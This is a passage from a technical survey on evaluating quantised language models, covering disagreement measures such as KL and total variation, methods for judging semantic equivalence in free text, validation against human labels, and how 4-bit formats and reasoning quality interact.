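Total variation also did better than KL at predicting acceptance rates in speculative decoding. This method speeds up a large model by having a smaller or compressed model draft several tokens, which the large model then accepts or rejects. With greedy decoding, the large model accepts a drafted token only if it would have chosen the same one. Felicio used measurements on fixed text to predict the acceptance rate for draft models running in vLLM. The average errors were 1.1% to 2.4% with total variation, compared with up to 5.1% on mathematics and about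 20% on code with KL.

### Where the ratio of one fails

The near-equality of token flips and total variation is an empirical pattern with exceptions. Felicio predicted the ratio in advance for three models outside the original 19. It stayed within the expected range for 37 of 38 copies that used real quantisation software or came from published releases, but for one model, Mistral-Nemo, the median ratio on code fell to 0.91.

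In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) report a larger exception for Laya, a small model that reads a question and picks one of several named options in a single step. The median ratio was 0.92 when they rounded its weights and used questions like those in its training, but 0.07 when they deleted layers instead. Deleting layers flattened the probabilities but mostly left the options in the same order. For example, a change from 0.90 and 0.10 to 0.60 and 0.40 has a total variation of 0.30 but no flip. In Felicio's larger models, copies with deleted layers behaved much like the others, so the effect depends on the model.

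Rounding Laya's weights gave a ratio of 1.83 on public benchmark questions unlike its training data, whereas Khan and Tiwari had predicted less than 0.6. They suggest that the unfamiliar questions produced many more near-ties, where a small shift can change the outcome. *Precision on Demand (2026)* uses the same pattern by switching a small model to higher-precision weights only at the steps where it is uncertain.

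The ratio also applies only when both figures come from the same positions. For LLaMA-3.1-8B on MMLU, Qamar and colleagues report total variations of 0.055 and 0.221 for two 4-bit formats, but similar answer flip rates of 2.5% and 2.9%. They measured total variation on the first token after the prompt, across the whole vocabulary, but chose each answer by scoring the complete text of the options. A format can move a lot of probability between tokens unrelated to the options.

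### Whether a lower KL means a better model

Counting changed tokens does not measure whether the changes do any harm. Many people who download quantised models use KL as a substitute for benchmarks because it takes less compute. *G²PTQ (2026)*, which proposes a quantisation method, calls KL a "reliable proxy" for overall degradation, arguing that benchmark scores are too noisy to reflect the small losses typical at 4 bits.

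In June 2026, Nikolić and colleagues tested this on 28 published quantised versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, a coding model from Mistral. They compared each version's KL with its average score on tests of coding, mathematics, tool use and instruction following. A rank correlation of −1 would mean that versions with a lower KL always scored higher.

| Versions compared | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Devstral-Small-2-24B |
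|---|---|---|
| All | −0.72 (28 versions) | −0.86 (41 versions) |
| Close to the reference | 0.00 (17 versions) | −0.24 (16 versions) |

KL clearly identified the badly damaged versions, most of them at 2 or 3 bits per weight. It was no detectable help in distinguishing among the versions close to the reference, which are the ones people usually choose between. Perplexity and the share of unchanged top tokens failed in the same way.

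The lower row is weaker evidence than it looks. With so few versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.53 to +0.54 for Qwen and from −0.63 to +0.33 for Devstral, so the analysis could have missed a useful correlation. Nikolić and colleagues also set the boundary at a KL below which the correlation was not statistically significant, so the weak result below it is partly due to that choice. When they instead selected versions that kept at least 99% of the reference's score, the correlations were −0.07 for Qwen and −0.23 for Devstral, but selecting versions with similar scores also weakens any correlation. The 17 Qwen versions scored between 0.707 and 0.731. If they hardly differ in real quality, much of that range is benchmark noise, and no measure could rank them.

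All four authors are affiliated with ByteShape, a company that publishes quantised models, and 18 of the 69 versions are its own. In the group of Qwen versions close to the reference, the two ByteShape versions have the highest KL values, and one of them has the best score. The company therefore benefits if people stop ranking models by KL.

A separate test on single prompts supports the conclusion more directly. Nikolić and colleagues took programming problems that only one of two quantised versions solved, and for each problem picked the version with the lower KL. Across five pairs of versions, this picked the version that had solved the problem 42% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

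Li and colleagues at MIT and NVIDIA report a result more favourable to KL. Ranking by KL gave the same order as ranking by accuracy for 82% of 44 pairs of quantised models. This is consistent with the Qwen and Devstral results, because some of the quantisation methods Li and colleagues compared differ by 5 to 12 points of accuracy on the same model, and KL is good at detecting large differences.

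They also found a failure that KL did not detect. One change to the quantisation of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B lowered KL by 30%, but when the quantised copy wrote full answers to hard problems, 12 of 191 reached the length limit, compared with 3 for the original model. Most of the 12 were programming answers stuck in a loop of debugging. KL was measured on text that the original model had written, which contains few such loops.

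### Volume and direction of disagreement

Simple arithmetic explains how a model can change a lot without scoring worse. Only drops and gains affect the number of correct answers, so

new score = old score + (gains − drops) / N

Suppose the reference model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a quantised copy has 40 drops and 35 gains.

| | Copy right | Copy wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
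| Reference right | 660 | 40 | 700 |
| Reference wrong | 35 | 265 | 300 |
| Total | 695 | 305 | 1,000 |

The copy's accuracy is 70.0% + (35 − 40)/1,000 = 69.5%. Accuracy has fallen by only half a percentage point, but 75 answers (7.5%) have changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

Nikolić and colleagues call the total of 75 the volume of disagreement. They call the proportion of gains, here 35/75 or 47%, its direction. With the same volume, accuracy would have fallen to 62.5% if all 75 had been drops and risen to 77.5% if all had been gains. Among the Qwen versions close to the reference, KL correlated strongly with volume (0.94) but only weakly with direction (−0.14). For Devstral, the correlations were 0.55 and −0.41. KL can therefore indicate roughly how many verdicts will change, but the tester has to mark the answers to find out whether the changes help.

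In Khan and Tiwari's tests, rounding Laya to 4 bits changed its choice on 171 of 800 public benchmark questions (21.4%). Of these changes, 52 were from right to wrong, 48 from wrong to right and 71 from one wrong option to another. Answers therefore switched between right and wrong on 12.5% of the 800 questions, but accuracy fell by only half a point. Many of the changes were between wrong options because Laya got most of these questions wrong before rounding.

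Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, propose correctness agreement, the share of questions that both models answer correctly. In the running example it is 660/1,000, or 66.0%. Two accuracies alone leave it wide open. With 70.0% and 69.5%, it could be anything from 39.5%, if the two models' errors never coincided, to 69.5%, if the copy solved nothing that the reference missed. When a report gives all three numbers, the answer flip rate follows from them:

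answer flip rate = old accuracy + new accuracy − 2 × correctness agreement

For the example, this is 70.0 + 69.5 − 132.0 = 7.5%.

Correctness agreement is easy to misread because it leaves out the questions that both models get wrong. Rababah and colleagues subtract their highest value, 68.2%, from 100% and call the result, 31.8%, a "decision flip rate", which counts every shared error as a flip. The accuracies in their tables, 80.8% and 71.0%, give a true rate of 15.4%. The same mistake would turn the 7.5% in the running example into 34%.

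Even the 15.4% figure is a doubtful measure of quantisation's effect. Accuracy on that benchmark fell by about ten points between the original Mistral-7B and its 8-bit copy, then barely changed between 8 bits and 4. Rounding to 8 bits normally has very little effect, so the original and the quantised copies were probably tested under different conditions.

### Choosing a measure

| What the tester wants to know | What to use |
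|---|---|
| How many next-token choices changed on this text | Token flip rate, counted directly |
| How many choices changed, from reports on different models or texts | Total variation |
| Which copy of one model has moved furthest on one text | KL or total variation |
| Whether a copy is badly damaged | KL or perplexity as a quick screen, then benchmarks |
| Which answers became right or wrong | Drops and gains, reported separately |
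| Which of two good copies does the task better | Task scores, with enough questions to exceed the noise |
| Whether long answers loop or never finish | Complete answers written by the altered model itself |

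## Measuring changed meaning in free text

Much of what people ask language models to write, such as summaries and explanations, has no answer letter to grade. To measure semantic fidelity, a tester has to put the altered model's text next to the reference model's and decide whether the two mean the same thing. Suppose the reference model wrote "The trial found no reduction in deaths at 30 days", and an altered copy wrote one of these:

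- "The trial found a reduction in deaths at 30 days." Only one word differs, but the two claims contradict each other.
- "The study did not show lower thirty-day mortality." Almost every word differs, but the meaning is the same.

A useful measure has to reject the contradiction and accept the paraphrase.

### Word overlap

The simplest measure divides the number of distinct words that both texts contain by the number that appear in either. The contradiction and the reference share 9 of their 11 distinct words, which gives 0.82. The paraphrase and the reference share only "the" out of 17, which gives 0.06. ROUGE-L, a standard measure based on the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, gives the contradiction 0.90 and the paraphrase 0.11.

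Word overlap takes very little compute and reliably finds identical texts, but no cut-off gives the right result for this example. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) notes that earlier work counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score against a reference answer was above 0.3. That rule would accept the contradiction and reject the paraphrase.

### Embedding similarity

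Testers usually compare two texts by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which are lists of numbers. The similarity is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction. This takes one pass of a fairly small model per text. Embeddings can match "deaths" with "mortality", but they mostly reflect topic, so adding or removing "no" may barely change the similarity.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a check in a working system that was meant to block a rewritten instruction if its cosine similarity to the original fell below 0.60. The check blocked none of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, including one that turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. Moving the cut-off would not have helped much, because those 56 scored between 0.83 and 1.00 and the 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99.

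People usually contradict a sentence by changing a word or two and paraphrase it by replacing most of the words, so an ordinary test set confounds meaning with wording. On pairs like these, 13 of 18 tests scored every contradiction as more similar than every paraphrase. Frias then built 80 pairs in four equal groups, with the same or opposite meaning and high or low word overlap. Among pairs with comparable overlap, nine embedding set-ups scored a same-meaning pair as more similar than an opposite-meaning one between 44% and 82% of the time, where chance is 50%, so the better models capture some of the difference. But the best cut-off typically moved by 0.26 between high-overlap and low-overlap pairs, so a single cut-off performs poorly even for those models. The set is small, and only one annotator labelled it.

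Rauba and colleagues' permutation test also relies on embeddings, so it could miss a quantised model that had started to drop the word "no".

### Entailment in both directions

An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and gives probabilities for three labels: entailment (the hypothesis follows from the premise), contradiction (the hypothesis conflicts with the premise) and neutral (neither). Swapping the two texts can change the label. "The trial found no reduction in deaths at 30 days or at one year" entails the reference sentence, but the reference sentence doesn't entail it, because the reference has no result for one year.

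The tester therefore runs the model twice, swapping the texts, and counts them as equivalent only if each entails the other. The trial contradiction should be classed as a contradiction both ways, and the paraphrase as entailment both ways. If only the reference text entails the altered one, the altered model has left something out, and if only the reverse holds, it has added something. The tester uses the lower of the two entailment probabilities as the score. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) uses the higher one, but explains that this checks whether texts are compatible and is not a strict test of equivalence.

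Two passes of a model with under a billion weights take little compute. The method works less well on long answers, because each answer usually contains some detail the other lacks. In *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026), 86% to 90% of comparisons between a model's answer and a reference summary were neutral. Entailment models can also fail on unfamiliar text. The one Frias tried ranked pairs correctly 83% of the time on one set and 53% on another that was written separately.

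### Comparing claim by claim

One score for a whole answer can hide a serious change. If an answer makes ten claims and the altered model reverses one, nine comparisons score 1 and one scores 0. The average is 0.90, which looks like light rewording, but the minimum is 0. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* that a response can stay similar overall while a medical condition, a number or the conclusion changes. They split both outputs into segments at punctuation marks, match each segment with its counterpart and look at the pairs that differ most.

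To measure how much a passage's length masks a change, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, altered one sentence in Wikipedia passages of up to 19 sentences and asked seven language models to rate the similarity of the two versions from 0 to 100. Average scores rose with length for every model. When the middle sentence of a 19-sentence passage was negated, GPT-5.6 Sol consistently gave near-perfect scores. These ratings are defensible, since 18 of the 19 sentences are identical, but they are unsuitable for a tester who needs to know whether anything important changed.

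People average in much the same way. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) compared human labels for whole summaries with sentence-by-sentence labels from five models. In one benchmark, all five models flagged at least one sentence in 40% of the summaries that people had labelled faithful to the source. An annotator checked 28 of those flagged sentences and found 22 unsupported. In the other three benchmarks, the share of summaries flagged was 2% to 14%.

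To compare answers claim by claim, a tester has a language model split each answer into short claims that make sense alone. The tester then checks every reference claim against the altered answer, and every altered claim against the reference. This gives separate counts of contradicted, missing and added claims. The reversed trial result counts as one contradiction, however many other claims stay the same.

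Splitting text into claims seems fairly reliable. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors checked 410 extracted claims by hand and found one that misstated the original and 13 that needed more context. But *DecMetrics* (2025) points out that the percentage score changes with the number of claims the same text is split into, so both answers need the same splitting method. If claims stay joined together, a checker may also accept the whole on evidence for one part, as happened in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026).

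The method takes more work than the others, since comparing two ten-claim answers requires splitting them into claims and then making 20 comparisons. It also produces more false alarms. If the checker wrongly flags 5% of unchanged claims, and its errors are independent, an unchanged answer with 20 claims has a 64% chance of at least one flag. A second check of each flagged claim, by a person or a different model, is therefore worth the extra work.

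### A language model as judge

A judge is a language model prompted to decide whether the two texts mean the same thing. In a typical prompt, from *FactCorrector* (2026), the judge is given five worked examples and must answer "Yes" or "No", with "No" required if the candidate adds or removes critical information. Judges can also take into account the question being answered. For example, *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) treats "The early Polish state" and "Poland" as the same answer to one of its questions, although they have no words in common.

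A judge should handle the trial pair well, because all seven models that Aksoy and colleagues tested penalised negations most heavily, followed by changed names and then swaps of "and" and "or". That order may not suit a lawyer, since replacing "or" with "and" can change who owes what. Each comparison needs a call to a large model, and often a second call with the texts in reverse order.

### Running the output where it is code

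If the outputs are programs, the tester can run both programs on the same inputs and compare the results. Suppose the reference program tests "treated < control" to decide whether deaths fell. A copy that tests "treated >= control" gives the opposite result on every input, so a single test exposes it. A copy that tests "control > treated" always gives the same result as the reference. A copy that tests "treated <= control" differs from the reference only when the two numbers are equal, so a test suite without that case will miss the difference.

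Harmless rewording doesn't change the result of executing a program, which is why Du and colleagues found far more agreement between test outcomes than between token sequences. Execution requires an isolated environment and good tests, and a pass-or-fail comparison counts two programs as the same even if they fail for different reasons.

### How the measures compare with human judgement

In *Revisiting NLI*, Balamurali and Cheng (2025) collected 3,000 answers from several models and had people decide whether each matched a reference answer. They then scored the same answers automatically. In the table, a correlation of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

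| Measure | Agreement with people | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 28.6% | 0.06 |
| BERTScore (compares word embeddings) | 48.8% | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 56.2% | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 83.6% | 0.64 |
| Entailment model | 83.6% | 0.65 |
| Entailment model plus exact text match | 84.5% | 0.66 |

The abstract gives 89.9% for the last method, but the results table gives 84.5%. The published scores imply that people accepted about 73% of the answers, so a measure that accepted every answer would have agreed with them about 73% of the time. The three best measures score too closely to rank, but the entailment model is hundreds of times smaller than GPT-4o is thought to be. Both judges are now old, and the answers are mostly short facts, which suits entailment.

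Word overlap did much better in Wu, Lin and colleagues' *Estimating LLM Consistency* (2025), where 2,976 people rated the similarity of pairs of answers from the same model. The rank correlation with human ratings was 0.73 for ROUGE and 0.75 for sentence embeddings. For Llama-3.2-3B, the four measures tested reached 0.84 to 0.91 on questions about a short story but only 0.60 to 0.70 on real users' prompts. Overlap works as a rough guide because two samples from one model often share wording when they share meaning. A high average correlation is still weak evidence that a measure detects one-word reversals of meaning, since these are presumably rare in such samples.

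### How often judges change their verdicts

Judges can also change their verdicts when they repeat the same comparison. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four judges choose the better of two answers and repeated every comparison ten times at temperature zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on one benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%. Gemini's changes were concentrated in close calls and mostly cancelled out, so the set of top-ranked models was the same in all ten runs. A tester can therefore trust the overall rate of changed answers more than the list of which answers changed.

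Repeating each judgement matters more when the judge model runs above temperature zero. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, ran two small OpenAI judges 50 times on each of 29 pairs of closely matched answers at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority for that pair. The order of the answers varied between runs, which may explain some of this disagreement. Rewriting the judge's prompt in equivalent words changed the majority verdict in 25% of cases, although that test covered only ten questions. A majority vote needed 11 runs to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time.

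In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) separate the effect of wording from ordinary noise. They gave 25 judges 880 items, each with two equivalent instructions, and issued each instruction twice. They measured the effect of rewording as the difference between a judge's agreement across the two wordings and its agreement with itself on identical prompts. Averaged over the judges stable enough to measure, rewording lowered agreement by 3.4 points for choosing the more relevant passage, 4.5 for choosing the better response, 5.7 for judging whether a statement was true and 18.1 for rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. Converting the coherence ratings to "high" or "low" reduced that last drop to 7.4 points. None of these tasks involves comparing meanings, but the results are a reason to ask a yes-or-no question about each claim rather than ask for a similarity score.

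A model's scores also depend on small details of the rating scale. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) found that 16% to 28% of GPT-4o's scores changed when they listed the score descriptions in a different order or replaced the digits with letters or Roman numerals.

A judge can score consistently and still be wrong. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested judges on student essays and found that their scores were highly repeatable, but that each judge was too harsh or too lenient in its own way. Averaging repeated scores from such a judge reduces the noise but not the bias.

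### Separating the judge's inconsistency from real differences

When a judge gives different texts different scores under different prompts, the raw scores mix the texts' quality with the prompts' effects. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, separate the two with a method from educational testing, where it distinguishes a student's ability from an exam question's difficulty. They score every text under four versions of the judge's prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. They then fit this model, in which j is the text, p the prompt version and k a score:

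P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αₚ × (θⱼ − βₚₖ)))

The quality θⱼ belongs to the text and is the same under every prompt. The threshold βₚₖ is the quality at which the judge has a 50% chance of giving a score of at least k, and αₚ is how sharply the judge distinguishes texts above the threshold from those below it. Both depend on the prompt. Suppose a text has quality 0.5 and αₚ is 2 under both the original prompt and a version with typos. If the threshold for a score of 4 is 0 under the original prompt, the text has a 73% chance of scoring at least 4. If the typos raise the threshold to 0.8, the chance falls to 35%. In the model, this fall is due to the prompt, because the text's quality hasn't changed.

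Choi and colleagues derive two figures from the fit.

- Prompt consistency measures how much the spread of quality among texts with the same score varies from one prompt to another. It is the standard deviation of that spread divided by its mean, and they accept values below 0.1.
- Marginal reliability is the share of variation in estimated quality that reflects real differences between texts and not uncertainty in the estimates. They accept values above 0.7.

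For the fluency of summaries, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had almost the same reliability (0.90 and 0.89), but their prompt consistency was 0.06 and 0.60 respectively. GPT-4o-mini could tell the texts apart, but how it used the scale depended on the prompt. For the understandability of dialogue, all seven judges had a reliability of 0.53 or less, so rewording the prompt alone was unlikely to make them reliable.

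The consistency figure doesn't detect a uniform shift in scores. If one prompt version lowers every score by one point, texts that shared a score still share one, so the spread doesn't change and the figure is a perfect 0. The thresholds would reveal the shift, as would a count of changed scores. The estimated quality is what the judge's scores have in common across prompts, so it includes any error the judge makes under every prompt. Choi and colleagues therefore compare it with human ratings as a second step.

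### Validating a measure against human labels

Any of these measures needs checking on the kind of text it will be used for.

1. Write down what counts as a change, including whether omissions count. Then have at least three people label a few hundred pairs of real outputs without seeing the measure's scores. They should label long answers claim by claim, because people overlook local errors when they label whole texts.
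2. Use one part of the sample to choose the judge's prompt and any threshold, and report results only on the rest. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) developed its judging rules on 50 samples and tested them on 50 others. The second part should ideally cover different topics or authors. A rule that Frias fixed in advance was right 75% of the time on one set of pairs and 53% on another from a separate writing session, counting same and different pairs equally.
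3. Compare the measure's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. In *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), the open model gpt-oss-120b matched the human majority on 92% of pairs, about as often as one worker matched the majority of the other four. Qwen3-32B managed 77% to 84%, mostly because it reported changes that people did not see.
4. Add control pairs with known answers: identical texts, paraphrases with low word overlap, and texts with one planted error. Both judges in *Decodability Is Not Validity* had already accepted the texts into which its authors planted errors, yet gpt-oss-120b alone still accepted 58% to 68% of those in which an opinion had become clearly stronger or weaker. When both judges had to accept a text, at most 18% got through.
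5. Find the measure's noise floor, which is the share of pairs it flags between two batches of outputs from the reference model.

When changes in meaning are rare, overall agreement can make a judge look better than it is. Suppose people find that 20 of 200 pairs changed meaning, and a judge flags 14 of those 20 but also 9 of the 180 unchanged pairs. It agrees with people on 185 pairs, or 92.5%, but misses 30% of the changes. A judge that always answered "same" would agree on 90%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance and dividing by the largest value that difference could take. Chance agreement for the first judge is 80.8%, so its kappa is (92.5 − 80.8) / (100 − 80.8) = 0.61, while the judge that always answered "same" would get 0.

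The same counts allow a rough correction of later results:

real rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

If this judge flags 70 of 1,000 new pairs, the estimate is (7% − 5%) / (70% − 5%), or about 3%. Most of the 70 flags would be false alarms. The estimate is imprecise because the catch rate was measured on only 20 changed pairs, which gives the catch rate a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 85%. Labelling more changed pairs would narrow that interval faster than labelling pairs at random.

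## Testing a quantised model

Bit width alone is a poor guide to how a quantised model will behave, because the loss in quality also depends on how the software rounds the weights, whether it rounds other numbers too, and the task.

### How rounding works

A signed 4-bit code can represent any of the 16 whole numbers from −8 to 7. To quantise a group of weights, the software chooses a step size, divides every weight by it and stores the nearest whole number. When the model runs, the software multiplies each stored number by the step. The step must be large enough for the biggest weight to fit. If the biggest weight is 0.70, a step of 0.1 is enough, because 0.70 becomes the code 7. If the group also contains a weight of 7.0, the step must be 1.0.

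| Original weight | Value used with step 0.1 | Value used with step 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| −0.31 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

One outlier, the weight of 7.0, has caused three of its neighbours to be rounded to zero and increased the fourth by almost half. Quantisation software limits this error by giving each small group of weights, often 32 or 128, its own step. An outlier then affects only its own group, but the extra steps take up space. *One Model, Two Precisions* (Khan and T, 2026) simulated a scheme in which 4-bit weights need 4.25 bits each in groups of 128 and 5 bits each in groups of 32. For the very small model Qwen3-0.6B, the 4-bit copy with groups of 128 gave a different answer from an 8-bit copy on 50.6% of multiple-choice questions, and groups of 32 reduced this to 44.0%.

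Plain rounding treats each weight separately. GPTQ, a widely used alternative, tries to preserve the output of a whole layer. It runs some sample text, called calibration data, through the model, and after rounding each weight it adjusts the remaining ones to cancel the error. Suppose the weights 0.12 and 0.04 always receive inputs of 1, so that together they contribute 0.16. Plain rounding gives 0.1 + 0 = 0.1. GPTQ rounds 0.12 to 0.1 and passes the missing 0.02 to the next weight, which becomes 0.06 and rounds to 0.1. The total of 0.2 is closer to 0.16, even though the second weight is now further from its original value. As *QuantForge* (2026) sets out, GPTQ minimises

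error = ‖X(W − Ŵ)ᵀ‖² / n

where X holds n calibration inputs, W the original weights and Ŵ the rounded ones.

AWQ (activation-aware weight quantisation) uses calibration data to find the weights that multiply large inputs, where rounding errors matter most. It enlarges those weights before rounding and shrinks their inputs by the same factor, which would leave the output unchanged if there were no rounding. For example, a weight of 0.04 would normally round to 0. Doubling it gives 0.08, which rounds to 0.1, and halving its input makes it act as a weight of 0.05. The step stays at 0.1 because 0.70 is still the largest weight in the group.

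### Activations and the attention cache

Some operators also quantise activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes for each token. This lets the graphics card multiply in low precision, but activations have more extreme outliers than weights do. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026) surveys the usual remedy, which is to transform the activations before rounding them and apply the reverse transformation to the weights. For example, a rotation can turn a single outlier of 7.0 among 128 numbers into 128 values of about 0.6, which can be rounded in much smaller steps.

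The attention cache, or KV cache, holds the keys and values, which are intermediate results for earlier tokens. It grows with the length of the text, so quantising it saves the most memory on long texts. In papers, W4A16 means 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, and W4A4KV4 means 4 bits for the weights, activations and cache.

The quantisation method can matter more than the number of bits. Liu, Sun and colleagues (*Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, 2025) quantised the key-value cache of a reasoning model with 7 billion weights to 4 bits in two ways. Average accuracy fell by 1.7 points with a simplified version of KVQuant and by 57 points with QuaRot, which uses rotations. In this model, a fixed offset added to the keys and values creates huge outliers. The KVQuant version rounds the keys and values before adding the offset, which QuaRot cannot do. On models with 14 and 32 billion weights,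 both methods reduced average accuracy by less than one point.

### Which 4-bit formats current models use

Weights can also be stored as 4-bit floating-point numbers. In the MXFP4 format, each number has a magnitude of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, and each block of 32 numbers shares a scale that must be a power of two. With a scale of 1/8, the four example weights become 0.75, −0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625. The smallest weight is not rounded to zero, but the two largest are less accurate than they were with an integer step of 0.1.

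NVIDIA's NVFP4 uses the same 4-bit values as MXFP4, but in blocks of 16 with a finer scale, and needs about 4.5 bits per weight instead of 4.25. Both formats have a wide gap between 4 and 6. *Four Over Six* (2025) points out that if the largest number in an NVFP4 block is scaled to 6, the block cannot represent any value between 67% and 100% of that number.

Several large open models are native 4-bit models, meaning that the developer released the main version in 4-bit form. Most are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks (experts) and use only a few for each token. The experts hold most of the weights, so developers often quantise them and keep the rest of the model at higher precision.

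| Model | What has 4 bits | Format | Native? |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | Expert weights | MXFP4 | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | Expert weights | Integers, groups of 32 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Expert weights | MXFP4 | Yes |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Weights | MXFP4, with 8-bit activations | Yes |
| Qwen3-32B-AWQ (Alibaba) | Weights | Integers, AWQ | No, made from Qwen3-32B |

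Moonshot used quantisation-aware training for Kimi K3, which applies the rounding during training so that the model can adapt to it. According to NVIDIA, this began at the supervised fine-tuning stage. Such a model may do far better than one rounded to the same format after training. When Liu and colleagues applied MXFP4 to the weights and activations of finished reasoning models, with a 4-bit cache, the 32-billion-weight model lost 12 points and the 7-billion-weight model lost 60. Kimi K3 also keeps its activations at 8 bits, so those results are a poor guide to its quality.

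The reference for a native 4-bit model is the released model itself, because expanding its weights to 16 bits changes how they are stored but restores no lost detail. The model card for *Kimi K2 Thinking* describes its speed-up as "lossless", but an outsider could check this only with a 16-bit version trained in the same way. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, which vLLM's *deepseek v4* documentation lists with 8-bit experts, is not a suitable reference for the finished model because the two also differ in training. When someone converts a native model to another format, such as from MXFP4 to NVFP4, testers can still measure fidelity against the released version.

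### Reasoning

Long reasoning could be especially vulnerable to quantisation, because an early error can affect thousands of later tokens. Liu and colleagues tested models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights on mathematics, science and programming. With 8-bit weights, activations and cache, the best method lost less than one point of average accuracy on every model. In their abstract, they also describe quantising only the weights to 4 bits as lossless, but in the detailed results for four models based on Qwen, the better of GPTQ and AWQ lost 0.8 to 1.6 points on three and gained 0.6 on the other.

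Losses grew quickly below that level. Using 3-bit weights lowered the 32-billion-weight model's score by 3.2 points and the 1.5-billion-weight model's by 10.7. Using 4 bits for weights, activations and cache lowered the 32-billion-weight model's score by 2.3 points and the two smallest models' scores by more than ten. Small differences on a single benchmark mean little, though. On 120 competition problems, the 7-billion-weight model scored 45% at 16 bits and 50% with 4-bit GPTQ, but each score has a standard error of about 4.5 points.

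The two main studies of quantised reasoning agree about output length once bit width is taken into account, although their main claims seem to conflict. The abstract by Liu and colleagues reports no increase in length, but the body of this earlier paper limits the claim to milder quantisation and reports longer outputs with 3-bit weights and with W4A4KV4. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, a 2026 study from Meta, reports much longer reasoning, but it also found that 4-bit weights or 8 bits throughout kept reasoning close to its original length.

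The Meta study also sorted the errors of the 1.5-billion-weight model on 500 mathematics problems. It classed an error as overthinking if the model reached the right solution but did not give it as the final answer.

| Version | Accuracy | Average reasoning tokens | Errors | Overthinking errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 85.6% | 5,200 | 72 | 19 (26%) |
| 3-bit weights, GPTQ | 71.6% | 6,800 | 142 | 39 (27%) |
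| W4A4KV4, FlatQuant | 66.4% | 8,000 | 168 | 64 (38%) |
| 3-bit weights, AWQ | 47.0% | 23,400 | 265 | 139 (52%) |

The headline figure of "up to 52%" comes from the last row, so it describes one small model, one method and one set of problems. With GPTQ at the same bit width, the number of overthinking errors doubled, but so did the number of other errors, so overthinking's share of all errors barely changed. Larger models were less affected. The 14-billion-weight model lost only 4.0 points of average accuracy with 3-bit AWQ, and the length of its reasoning grew much less.

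The researchers used GPT-5 to classify the errors, tuning the prompt until its labels agreed with human labels more than 95% of the time. They also made words such as "wait" and "alternatively" less likely during generation. This shortened the reasoning by 12% to 23% and generally preserved or improved accuracy, which suggests that much of the extra hesitation was unnecessary.

### Difficult tasks and isolated failures

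Quantisation often lowers scores more on harder problems. With W4A4KV4, the 32-billion-weight model tested by Liu and colleagues lost 4.2 points on competition mathematics, 1.4 on a mixed set and nothing on school problems. But in *Exploring the Trade-Offs*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) tested models from 1 billion to 405 billion weights on 13 datasets and concluded that scores do not always fall most on hard tasks.

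Part of the disagreement comes from whether people measure losses in percentage points or as a share of the original score. One 4-bit GPTQ copy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 76.7% to 70.0% on school mathematics and from 11.7% to 8.9% on a much harder set. The drop in points was larger on the school problems, where the score had further to fall, but the copy lost 24% of its original score on the hard problems and 9% on the school ones.

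Small models were also fragile in this test. Llama-3.2-1B's score on school mathematics fell from 33.4% to 8.0% with 4-bit GPTQ and to 18.0% with 4-bit AWQ, but an 8-bit floating-point copy scored 34.0%. Models with 70 billion weights usually stayed stable at 4 bits.

However, large models also had isolated failures. A 4-bit AWQ copy of Llama-3.1-405B fell from 76.2% to 47.5% on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions. On five other tests in the same group, its score changed by less than 1.5 points. On an older group of six tests, its average rose from 81.9% to 82.2%, so a tester who ran only those would have judged the copy at least as good as the original. An 8-bit copy made with SmoothQuant, which moves outliers from the activations into the weights, fell from 60.0% to 18.2% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Although users would get the bad outputs whatever the cause, such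 sudden losses look more like a fault in one copy or its software than a general effect of rounding.

### Social bias

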